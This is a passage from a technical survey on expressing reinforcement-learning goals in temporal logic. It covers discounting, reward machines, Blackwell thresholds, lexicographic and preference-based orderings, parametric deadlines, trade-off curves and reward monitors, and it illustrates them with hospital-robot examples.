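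Alur and colleagues give a practical method for the case where every operator has the same discount. They build a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards equals the formula's value exactly. Any standard learning algorithm can then learn from these rewards.

When a formula uses different discounts, the best policy can be impossible to store in finite memory. In one example, an agent waits in a starting state for a random time and then enters a state where p holds. It can stay there for any length of time before moving to a state where q holds. The formula F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p ∧ F_λ₂ q rewards both staying longer and moving earlier. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the agent should stay for about 74 steps if the wait took one step, 127 if it took ten and 475 if it took fifty. The wait has no upper limit, so the agent would need an unbounded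 counter.

If discounts are only aids to learning, the designer should use the same discount everywhere, which avoids the problem. On the preference view, however, λ₁ represents how much the user wants p to start early and λ₂ how much they want it to last, so the designer should not set them equal just to make the algorithm run better.

Designers can make temporal tasks learnable without discounts. They can fix a time limit and use a version of LTL for finite runs, but some formulas with different meanings then become equivalent. Alur and colleagues give the example of GF p, "p keeps happening", and FG p, "p eventually holds for good", which both mean that p holds at the last step. Algorithms can also learn plain LTL with guarantees if the designer provides some information about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

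### From formulas to rewards

GLTL and discounted LTL change the formula. Other researchers keep plain LTL and look for rewards and discounts under which the best policy for the rewards is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first translate the formula into an automaton that follows the run. Some of its states are "accepting", and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. For GF grant, which requires infinitely many grants, each grant can bring the automaton to an accepting state.

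Bozkurt and colleagues use two discounts. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that visits an accepting state at every step gets a total of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A run with only b accepting visits gets at most 1 − γ_B^b, which shrinks to 0 as γ_B approaches 1. They prove that each policy's expected reward tends to its probability of satisfying the formula, provided that both discounts approach 1 and γ does so faster.

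They also explain why the discount cannot be 1. Q-learning, the algorithm they use, keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it using the estimate for the next state. Without discounting, more than one set of estimates can be internally consistent. If every estimate starts at 1, the corrections never lower any of them, so the agent never learns which actions fail.

In one experiment, a robot on a grid moved as intended with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise, and had to reach a safe area without entering an unsafe cell. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk. With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 training episodes, the robot learned a longer route with no risk.

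These values would not suit every environment. The server that issues one grant every thousand steps satisfies GF grant, while a server that grants at each of the first hundred steps and then stops for good does not. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, however, the first earns about 0.50 and the second about 0.63. With γ_B = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999999, they earn about 0.91 and 0.10, which is the right order. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every finite environment has some γ beyond which the order is right, but their proof uses the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, which the agent does not know.

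Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, offers a rule for computing the numbers, from work first published with Marta Kwiatkowska in 2023. It uses three properties of the environment under a given policy:

- A is the expected number of accepting visits before the agent gets stuck in a region where it can no longer satisfy the formula.
- B is the expected number of non-accepting states that the agent visits before it enters a region where success is certain.
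- N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in that region.

The reward for an accepting visit should then be at most 1/A, and the discount γ at non-accepting states should be 1 − 1/(A·N + B). In Shao's test environment, a corridor of tempting accepting states leads to a dead end, while the real goal lies behind a gate that opens at random. A and B are at most 10 and N is 1, so the rule gives a reward of 0.1 and γ = 0.95. In the experiments, the agent failed to learn the best policy with γ = 0.9 or a reward limit of 0.5, but γ = 0.995 or a limit of 0.01 did no harm.

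The rule is better taken as a first guess, although Shao presents these values as sufficient. Suppose the corridor has ten accepting states and each gives a reward of 0.1. An agent that walks down it receives 1 − 0.9^10, about 0.65, and never satisfies the formula. If the gate opens half the time, the correct policy receives at most 0.5, which is less. The rule omits the gap between satisfaction probabilities that Bozkurt and colleagues need. Shao's experiments avoided this problem by starting with very small rewards and raising them as accepting visits accumulated.

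When A, B and N are unknown, Shao suggests upper bounds that depend only on the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability. For A and B, the bound is the number of states divided by that probability. This bound fails if mistakes send the agent back to the start. For example, suppose there are ten states in a row, and each step leads forward with probability ½ and back to the first state otherwise. The bound is 10/½ = 20 steps, but reaching the last state takes 1,022 steps on average, because the agent needs nine successes in a row.

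### The Blackwell threshold

The rewards in Bozkurt and colleagues' method change with the discount factor γ. When the rewards are fixed, the Blackwell threshold defines more exactly how close to 1 γ must be. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, for any γ above it, every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. A policy that is optimal for one γ above the threshold is therefore optimal for every larger γ.

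Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why the threshold exists. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. At any given state, the values of two policies are therefore either equal for every γ or equal for only finitely many γ. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that choose one action based only on the current state, so above some γ below 1, the ranking of these policies at each state no longer changes.

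For a task like F p, the learner receives a reward of 1 the first time p holds and nothing otherwise. The expected discounted reward is then the average of γ^n, where n is the delay. When γ is close to 1, this is roughly the probability of reaching p, minus a small penalty for delay proportional to 1 − γ. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore maximises the probability first and uses speed only to break ties, which is what the learning view needs.

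The problem is that the threshold can be very close to 1. Earlier work had found environments with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must grow like 2^(n/3). *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, October 2026) raised this bound considerably. It assumes that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. For every n, M and W, it then gives an environment in which 1/(1 − γ) must exceed (2W − 1)·M^(n−1).

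Their environment is again a row of n states with a return to the start. In terms of rewards, an agent in the first state can do nothing and earn 0 forever, or lose 1 to make an attempt. An attempt succeeds if n − 1 steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/M, and a success earns 1 at every step from then on. The endless reward is worth about 1/(1 − γ) and the chance of winning it is 1/M^(n−1), so an attempt is worthwhile only if 1/(1 − γ) is greater than about M^(n−1). With 20 states and M = 2, the agent gives up unless γ is above about 0.999998. An agent that keeps trying, however, is certain to succeed eventually.

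Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that 1/(1 − γ) never needs to be much larger than 4W·M^(n−1) times the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1. For the same 20 states with W = 1, that is about 7 × 10^11. The worst case is smaller in deterministic environments, but even there the required 1/(1 − γ) can grow faster than any power of n.

These are worst cases, and Shao's corridor needed a discount factor no higher than about 0.95. But a designer who wants a guarantee must plan for the worst case unless they know that their environment is better behaved. Discounting was meant to make learning computationally feasible, and a discount factor close to 1 removes that benefit, because the running time of some learning methods grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9999 multiplies that time by a million.

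### Unknown environments

Every finite environment has a safe discount, but its value depends on the environment. To compute the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues, a designer needs the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator M of the transition probabilities. They note that M arises naturally if the designer estimates those probabilities from data. With 1,000 trials of each action, M is 1,000. More data then gives a larger M, which pushes the guaranteed discount closer to 1.

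The guarantee also covers only the estimated model. An action that slips once in 100,000 steps will probably not slip in 1,000 trials, so its estimated chance of slipping will be zero. Moving the discount closer to 1 cannot correct that error. The designer also cannot easily check afterwards whether γ was high enough. Shao checked this with PRISM, a program that computes the exact probability that a policy satisfies a formula, but PRISM needs a complete model of the environment.

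A designer who holds the learning view should be happy to drop the discount once the environment is known. Algorithms can compute the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula directly from a known MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method that finds Blackwell optimal policies by solving a series of linear programs, without choosing a discount factor. A designer who uses the discount to express impatience should want to keep it even then, which is a way to tell the two views apart.

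Partial knowledge helps. For example, a designer may know that every slip has a probability of at least 0.001, or that the agent can always recover within ten steps. But such knowledge is rarely given with the task, and it also allows an agent to learn some plain LTL tasks with guarantees.

A designer may be able to train with γ = 0.999 without knowing whether the threshold is higher. If it is, the discount may determine whether a quick policy is preferred to a reliable one, or may give little weight to a failure that is likely only after many thousands of steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the system will run and how much the user minds a late failure. Treating the discount as an aid to learning doesn't answer these questions about preferences.

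## The view that orderings should replace the numbers

A hospital manager who buys a delivery robot may not know whether late medicine is worth half as much as prompt medicine, but will know that medicine matters more than post. On the third view, a designer should ask people only for judgments such as which of two outcomes is better, which requirement comes first, or what range of delays is tolerable. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, give a typical request. A home robot's battery may not last for all three of its chores (laundry, dishes and dinner), and its owner cares most about dinner and next about the dishes. They express such wishes in a version of LTL[F], so somebody has to turn the ranking into numbers, a step that defenders of orderings would skip.

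Proponents argue that an ordering leaves less room for arbitrary choices, because a late grant ranks below a prompt one whether the designer scores the late grant ½ or ¾. They also argue that people often have only partial preferences. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) point out in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* that people must decide with limited information and time, and that some outcomes, such as harm to one person and the rescue of several, lack a common basis for comparison.

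The hospital robot can illustrate the main methods. On each round it should avoid colliding with anyone, take medicine to a ward and take post to an office, so the requirements are G ¬collision, F medicine and F post.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the designer ranks the requirements by importance. The better of two policies is the one with the higher probability of satisfying the top requirement. If those probabilities are equal, the comparison moves to the next requirement, and so on. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) defines it for a controller that faces both chance and an opponent.

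Suppose the robot has a collision on 10 of every 10,000 rounds if it makes its deliveries, and on 9 if it stays at its dock, because people walk into it. Staying at the dock scores 0.9991 on the collision requirement and 0 on medicine. Making the round scores 0.9990 and 1. Giving the collision requirement strict priority therefore favours the dock. Over 10,000 rounds, the hospital avoids one collision and goes without 10,000 deliveries of medicine. Putting medicine first does not help, since the robot would then accept any number of collisions to raise the chance of delivery by 0.0001.

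This follows directly from the axioms in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which builds on a 1954 theorem of Melvin Hausner. Hausner dropped von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom and found that a list of utilities, compared lexicographically, can still represent a person's preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The person then compares the probability of safety first, and expected utility only to break ties. According to the paper, such priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which "may be less common in practice". It also keeps continuity for the safe outcomes, so their utilities are still ordinary numbers.

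Some planners go further and make the top requirement absolute. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) admits only policies whose runs satisfy an LTL formula, and then ranks several costs by priority. If the formula were G ¬collision, no policy would qualify in this hospital.

The usual repair is a tolerance. If the designer treats collision probabilities within 0.0005 of each other as equal, the robot makes its round. But the tolerance is a number, and it means that the hospital will accept up to five more collisions in 10,000 rounds for any gain in deliveries, however small. It can also make the comparisons circular. Suppose the robot can drive at three speeds:

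| Speed | No collision | Medicine on time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9990 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.9986 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 0.9982 | 0.8 |

With a tolerance of 0.0005, medium beats slow and fast beats medium, but slow beats fast. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) avoids this cycle by keeping every policy within the tolerance of the best available on the first objective, then choosing among those by the second. Here that gives medium. If the slow speed is unavailable, however, the best collision score falls to 0.9986 and the robot drives fast, so its choice between medium and fast depends on an option it would not have taken.

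Learning algorithms need a tolerance even when the designer wants strict priority. The algorithm of Skalse and colleagues keeps a table of estimated action values for each objective. In each state it discards every action that falls more than τ below the best on the first objective, repeats this for each later objective with the remaining actions, and picks at random from those left. With τ = 0, small errors in the estimates would nearly always leave a single action after the first objective, so the later objectives would have no influence. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the optimal policy under strict priority if τ is smaller than the gaps between the true values of different actions, but the designer generally cannot know those gaps in advance. For any τ, they bound the eventual loss on the first objective by τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.01 for τ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99. Tercan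 and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods with thresholds as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal at all.

### Rulebooks

Strict priority has had its largest test in self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method they used at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that measures how badly a run violates a requirement, and a rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher rule less.

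In one of the rulebook examples, moved here from a road to a hospital corridor, a robot meets a parked trolley. It can stop, pass in its own lane with 0.6 metres of clearance, or cross the centre line and pass with one metre. The top rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules, to keep clear of obstacles and to stay in lane, which are not ranked against each other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the rulebook leaves the choice between the other two open until someone ranks clearance against lane keeping.

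Suppose the designer ranks the clearance rule first. This rule measures how far the robot's distance from the trolley falls short of a minimum C₀. If C₀ is 1 metre, squeezing past violates the rule, so the robot crosses the line. If C₀ is 0.5 metres, neither option violates it, so the lane rule decides and the robot stays in lane. Changing the threshold has the same effect as swapping the order of the two rules. Censi and colleagues suggest learning C₀ from data. When they merge two rules of equal rank into one, they also need a constant to weigh one against the other.

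They estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. They consider every priority open to debate except human safety, which comes first, and they want public debate and regulation, not engineers, to settle the important ones. This is an argument for orderings, since the public can more easily debate whether clearance comes before lane keeping than whether a weight should be 0.7.

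People's judgments agree with such rankings fairly well. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalise 19 driving rules. These can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. They tested one ranking against human choices between pairs of car trajectories in 92 scenarios, and it agreed with the human choice on 80.9% of pairs. This is close to the highest agreement one could expect, because the median annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

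But the ranking that fits best varies with the situation. When pedestrians walked close to the car, annotators mostly wanted it to hold its course, while the standard ranking favoured swerving to leave more room. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though this was measured on the same judgments used to choose the rankings. The details of each rule also matter. Requiring only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs.

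Chang and colleagues also turn the ranking back into numbers to score driving agents. A rule with m rules below it gets weight 2^m, and a run's error is the total weight of the rules it violates. With four rules in strict order the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so within one run a violation of the top rule outweighs violations of all the others combined. But the benchmark also averages errors over many runs, where one violation of the top rule, such as a collision, counts as much as eight violations of the lowest.

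### Ranked degrees of satisfaction

An ordering can also replace the grades within a single requirement. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, rank four outcomes for the requirement G p. From best to worst, p always holds, p fails only finitely often, p both holds and fails infinitely often, or p holds only finitely often.

In a hospital version of an example from Dimitrova and colleagues, a robot should never enter a narrow passage while someone is in it and never cross a quiet ward, but when the passage is occupied it must do one or the other. A robot that alternates satisfies and breaks each rule infinitely often, while one that always crosses the ward keeps the passage rule perfectly and permanently fails the ward rule. Dimitrova and colleagues prefer the robot that alternates because they first count how many rules hold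 at least infinitely often. They note that counting perfectly kept rules first reverses the choice, and that the right order depends on the application. Their scale also cannot distinguish a robot that alternates evenly from one that crosses the ward on 999 of every 1,000 trips when the passage is occupied.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for designers who have no priorities. It commits to a maximal set of objectives that the system can guarantee. A variant adds stronger guarantees when an opportunity arises during a run.

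### Preference orders over temporal goals

Instead of ranking requirements, a person can rank outcomes, each of which is a temporal formula. The hospital manager might distinguish four:

- A: medicine first, then post, or ¬post U (medicine ∧ X F post).
- B: medicine only.
- C: no medicine.
- D: post first, then medicine.

The manager ranks A best and C worst but cannot compare B with D. Rahmani and colleagues study a preference with the same structure, for a robot bee that pollinates three kinds of flower. They turn the formulas into an automaton whose states record the outcome so far, and combine it with the MDP to give each policy a probability of ending in each outcome. They then compare policies by stochastic dominance.

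If we consider only A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, one policy dominates another when it gives at least as high a chance of A and at least as high a chance of B or better, with one of the two strictly higher. A route with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C dominates a route with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the ranking is enough to choose the first route without assigning numerical values to the outcomes.

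Suppose a safe route gives B for certain, and a shortcut gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The shortcut is more likely to give A, and the safe route is more likely to give B or better, so neither dominates, whether p is 0.999 or 0.001. The missing information is the value of p at which the manager would be indifferent between the routes, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility for B.

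Any manager would have a view about which route to take at p = 0.001, when the shortcut almost always leaves the ward without medicine, so the ranking omits something the manager knows. A defender could reply that either route will do if the manager has no view, but that reply doesn't apply to this case.

When some outcomes are incomparable, the designer must also choose a version of dominance. Rahmani and colleagues use strong, weak and weak* orders. The weak order compares, for each outcome, the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome. The weak* order compares the chance of avoiding that outcome and everything below it. Suppose one policy gives B or D with equal chances, so the medicine always arrives, and another gives A or C with equal chances. The chances of "B or better" and "D or better" are each ½ under both policies, and only the second policy ever gives A, so it wins under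 the weak order. Under the weak* order the first policy wins, because it always avoids C. The strong order leaves the two policies incomparable. The manager's ranking is the same in all three cases, and the choice of order determines how much risk the robot takes.

Rahmani and Fu drop the assumption that the person can write down the goals. The person sees pairs of finite runs, and for each pair says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The algorithm then works as follows:

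1. It groups runs that the person finds equally good, directly or through a chain of comparisons.
2. It orders the groups by the person's strict preferences, and fills in what follows by transitivity.
3. It builds a tree with a state for every beginning of a run in the sample, and labels the state at the end of each run with that run's group.
4. It goes through the states and tries to merge each with an earlier one. It rejects a merger that would force together two states with different labels.

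In the hospital, "nothing delivered" and "post delivered" both count as C. But merging these states would be a mistake, because delivering medicine leads from one to B and from the other to D. If the sample contains those longer runs, the algorithm rejects the merger. It can merge "post delivered twice" with "post delivered", which lets it rank runs that the person never saw.

Rahmani and Fu prove that finding the smallest automaton consistent with an arbitrary sample is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for this probably doesn't exist. Their algorithm is efficient and finds the right automaton if the sample covers enough cases. They tested it on the bee robot, with a computer generating the answers from a known preference. With 50 runs in the sample, it recovered the preference in 1 of 10 trials. With 200 runs, each compared with half of the others, it succeeded in 9 of 10, but that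 takes at least 10,000 comparisons. The method also assumes that the answers contain no mistakes. If a person even once mistakenly calls a run from B and a run from D equally good, the method merges the two groups. Even a perfect automaton ranks only finished runs, so it doesn't settle the choice between the safe route and the shortcut.

### Time bounds as variables

For delays, the designer can leave the deadline open. Parametric LTL, which Rajeev Alur and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds the operators F_≤x and G_≤y, where x and y are variables. Of these, PROMPT-LTL keeps only F_≤x. With the formula G(order → F_≤x medicine), the designer can ask whether there is a single x such that medicine always arrives within x steps of an order. A robot that takes one step for the first order, two for the second and so on satisfies plain G(order → F medicine), but no x bounds its delays.

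*Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes an algorithm that can answer the question without trying values of x. The controller colours each step red or green, and must change colour infinitely often. The designer replaces "within x steps" with "before the colour has changed twice", which ordinary LTL can express. If no colour lasts longer than k steps, every delivery comes within 2k steps. Conversely, if the robot can always deliver within k steps, the controller can hold each colour for at least k steps and satisfy the new formula.

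Building a controller from a PROMPT-LTL formula is therefore no harder in the worst case than building one from an LTL formula. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann, 2015) shows the same for several controllers that run in step. *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (2011) studies how to find the best bound, and *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) studies faster ways to approximate it.

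Suppose the best bound is 40 minutes. This is a fact about the robot and the building, and the manager still has to decide whether 40 minutes is tolerable, which is much easier than deciding how a discount function should fall from one minute to the next. But once the manager accepts 40 minutes, the variable becomes a threshold, and a robot that always takes 39 minutes passes just like one that always takes five.

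Chance causes a further problem. If the robot needs a lift that is busy at each step with probability ½, it waits more than 20 steps only about once in a million times, yet no bound x holds on every run. That answer is correct but of little use to the manager. A designer can ask instead for a bound that holds with probability 0.999, but someone must choose that number too. With separate bounds x for medicine and y for post, many pairs may work, such as 10 and 60 minutes or 25 and 30, and the manager has to choose between them.

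### Trade-off curves

The last method shows the manager all the options worth considering. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the Pareto optimal policies form a trade-off curve. Kousha Etessami and colleagues studied such curves for temporal requirements in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008). Rahmani and colleagues prove that searching for an undominated policy, as they do, amounts to searching for a Pareto optimal one, so the safe route and the shortcut both lie on such a curve.

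Suppose the robot can choose between three routes, with these chances of delivering each item before the end of a shift:

| Route | Medicine | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Ward first | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Loop | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Office first | 0.60 | 0.98 |

By choosing at random between two routes, the robot can also achieve, on average, any pair of scores on the straight line between theirs. A fourth route scoring 0.80 on both goals would be excluded because the loop scores higher on each.

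Most managers would pick the loop at once. A designer who maximised a weighted average of the two chances would also pick it, for any weight on medicine between about 0.18 and 0.96. The best argument for showing the curve is that the manager doesn't have to find an exact weight, because very different weights lead to the same route.

The choice holds only for this curve, though. If the hospital adds a lift, the routes change and the manager has to choose again, whereas a weight or a priority order would still apply. The designer also needs a model of the building to compute the curve.

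The number of points needed to describe the curve also grows quickly with the number of goals. If 20 points describe the trade-off between two goals well enough, three goals need about 20 × 20 = 400 points, and six need about 3.2 million. Nobody can look through that many, so the designer has to decide which ones to show, or ask for a priority order or weights to narrow them down.

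## The view that graded logics only move the difficulty of reward design

The designer still has to choose some numbers when using break-even probabilities, expiring operators or priority orders. Sceptics conclude that a graded logic makes reward design no easier, because the designer faces the same choices in a different notation.

The complaint predates graded logics. Almagor and colleagues report it about formal methods in general, which "merely shift the difficulty" to the specification. For example, a server that grants at every step, whether or not anyone asked, satisfies G(req → F grant), so a checker will pass it if the engineer forgot to rule that out. With ordinary LTL, engineers can at least test whether any run satisfies the formula, or whether it holds only because its condition never arises. Almagor and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody yet had such tools for graded specifications,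 or much experience with them. These tests would not catch a badly chosen constant, since the request formula passes them whether a late grant is worth ½ or ¾.

This view is strongest when a learning agent has to satisfy the formula, because software then compiles the formula into a reward. For a single request, a reward function that gives 1 for a prompt grant, ½ for a late one and 0 for none defines the same task as the formula with ∇_½. Discounts in the formula also match discounts in the reward, as Alur and colleagues show with reward machines for formulas with a single discount. A designer who doesn't know whether ½ is the right reward for a late grant therefore doesn't know whether it is the right quality constant.

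### The penalty example

The best reply comes from Littman and colleagues, who compare reward design to programming. The environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the agent's policy is the output. A good program should work on every input. They think rewards work well when everything that matters can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy. But it is hard to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork, and designers often have to change such penalties when the environment changes.

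In their example, a robot should reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The robot has two actions. The first always passes through one bad state and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the robot slips into another bad state and stays there forever. The first action never achieves what the designer wants, so the second is better for every p below 1.

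A designer might try a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of r for every step in a bad state. A penalty of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ). The first action is therefore worth −r + γ, and the second is worth (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ). The second is worth more only if

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

The table shows the value that the penalty r must exceed.

| Risk p of getting stuck | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
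|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 | no penalty works |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | no penalty works | no penalty works |
| 0.19 | 3.04 | no penalty works | no penalty works |
| 0.2 | no penalty works | no penalty works | no penalty works |

With γ = 0.8, a designer who tuned the penalty r to 0.2 in a room with p = 0.1 would get the wrong behaviour in a room with p = 0.15, where r must exceed 0.48. From p = 0.2 upwards, no positive penalty produces the right behaviour. At p = 0.3, Littman and colleagues calculate that r would have to be below −0.48, which means rewarding the robot for bumping into things.

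A discounted reward penalises every visit to a bad state. With γ = 0.8, staying in a bad state forever counts as five visits, so a 20% risk of it has the same expected penalty as one certain visit, however large the penalty per visit. Raising γ makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, getting stuck counts as 100 visits, so a 1% risk is enough to match one certain visit, whatever the penalty. A designer who raises γ towards 1 to get an "eventually" task right can therefore make the penalty ineffective.

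In LTL the task is ¬bad U goal, "not bad until goal". The first action satisfies it with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below 1 and the designer has no number to retune. (At one point the paper names the first action as optimal under the formula. This must be a slip, since that action always passes through a bad state.)

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function gives the right incentives when p = 0.3, but this holds only for rewards that treat all bad states alike. A reward that penalised the first action's bad state and ignored the other would work for every p. But the designer would need to know the room's layout to write that reward, and would need to write a new one for each new room.

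The formula adds memory. The extra states that Littman and colleagues derive from it record whether the robot has already been in a bad state, so later visits change nothing. A designer could add this one bit by hand, but the work grows with the task. The server's discounted request formula, for instance, needs a record of the longest wait so far. Software that derives the memory from the formula saves this work and avoids the mistakes of doing it by hand.

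The example has two limits as a defence of graded logics. The first is that ¬bad U goal contains no grades. In a room so narrow that every route touches something, the formula has probability 0 under every policy, so a robot that brushes one chair scores the same as one that knocks over all the tables. A designer who cares about the difference has to grade the outcomes, for example with a penalty per collision.

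The other limit concerns learning, for which Littman and colleagues use an "until" that continues with probability μ at each step and otherwise expires. Suppose the robot can take either a safe detour that reaches the goal in ten steps or the risky action, which takes two steps and fails with probability p = 0.1. With μ = 0.9, the detour succeeds with probability 0.35 and the risky action with 0.73. With μ = 0.99, the detour is slightly better, at 0.90 against 0.88. But if the detour takes twenty steps, its probability falls to 0.82 and the risky action is better again. How high μ must be therefore depends on the room, as the size of the penalty did.

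### Weights in reward monitors

Recent systems still require the designer to choose numbers. The reward monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli have them in three places. Each formula has a weight that multiplies its satisfaction value. A violation penalty, zero or negative, replaces all other rewards for the rest of the episode once the agent breaks a safety rule. A labelling function turns the agent's observations into values between 0 and 1 for the basic statements.

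The violation penalty is another useful piece of memory. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car, which should not be able to make up later for running a red light. With an ordinary sum of rewards, the designer would have to find a penalty large enough to outweigh all the reward the car could still earn.

The weights and labels together work like the coefficients of a handwritten reward. In cartpole, the goal is at position 2 and the "reach goal" label is the cart's position divided by 2. With a weight of 2 on that formula, each unit of distance toward the goal adds 1 to the reward at each step. The formula for balance has weight 4, and "always" keeps the lowest value so far. A single tilt of 3 degrees, a quarter of the way to the angle limit, therefore lowers the reward by 1 at each step for the rest of the episode. An agent should accept a 3-degree tilt if it brings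 the cart more than one unit closer to the goal early on. Nobody specified this trade-off directly, but it follows from the two weights, the position of the goal and the angle limit.

Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the reward. As printed, the "reach goal" label has no upper limit, so a cart at position 2.3 gets 1.15, more than it would get at the goal, even though the formula only requires it to reach the goal position and stay there.

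Some labels are themselves small reward functions. In the lunar lander task, "soft landing" is a sum of scores for closeness to the landing pad, upright angle and low rotation, each multiplied by 0.33. The sum counts only when the closeness score is at least 0.8. In the taxi task, where the agent fetches a passenger and drops them off, the weights include 100 for reaching the destination, 30 for reaching the passenger, −50 for hitting a wall, −25 for a drop-off in the wrong place and −1 for each step.

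Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in twelve standard environments. They compared a handwritten reward, usually the one supplied with the environment, with a monitor that uses true-or-false formulas and one that uses graded formulas. They scored each episode with a separate measure of task completion, hidden from the agent, and averaged the scores over training. The table gives results for the six tasks with continuous states, where grading should help most.

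| Task | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false monitor on all six tasks, and the handwritten reward beat the graded monitor on five. The two largest gains from grading, in acrobot and pendulum, are hard to interpret. In acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, the graded monitor gives the formula for reaching the height a weight of 50 instead of 10 and adds a formula that rewards upward speed, so grading was not the only change. In pendulum the weights are the same, but the true-or-false label "upright" requires the cosine of the angle to equal exactly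 1, which almost never happens in a continuous simulation.

On the small grid worlds, Adalat and Belardinelli mostly went back to true-or-false labels, because graded labels based on distance drew agents towards squares near the goal that were full of obstacles. They say the gap between the two monitors depends entirely on how well the designer can define a graded measure for each environment. This nearly concedes the sceptic's point, because defining such a measure is most of the work of reward design.

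### Formulas written by language models

Robots produce continuous measurements, so roboticists often use signal temporal logic (STL), whose basic statements compare a signal with a limit. Its robustness score is the margin by which a run meets or misses a requirement. If a joint's torque is 15 newton-metres and its limit is 18, the margin is 3. Margins combine by the same minimum and maximum rules as satisfaction values, and a positive score means the run satisfies the formula.

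When "and" takes the smaller of two margins, the choice of units can act as a hidden weight. If a torque is 3 newton-metres below its limit and a body is 0.05 metres above its minimum height, the margins are 3 and 0.05, so "and" returns the height margin. If the designer measures height in centimetres instead, the height margin becomes 5, so "and" returns the torque margin. Designers therefore often divide each margin by a scale, which they also have to choose.

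Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, try to get the thresholds from data. They ask two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, to write STL formulas for a four-legged robot with the thresholds left blank. They fill these in from runs of expert controllers, 50 for each of three speed ranges. A high quantile of the expert's errors becomes an upper limit, and a low quantile of a quantity such as body height becomes a lower limit. They discard any formula that the expert violates more than half the time. They sort the remaining formulas into groups for safety, speed tracking and gait, squash each group's margin into the range from −1 to 1, and take a weighted sum of the three results.

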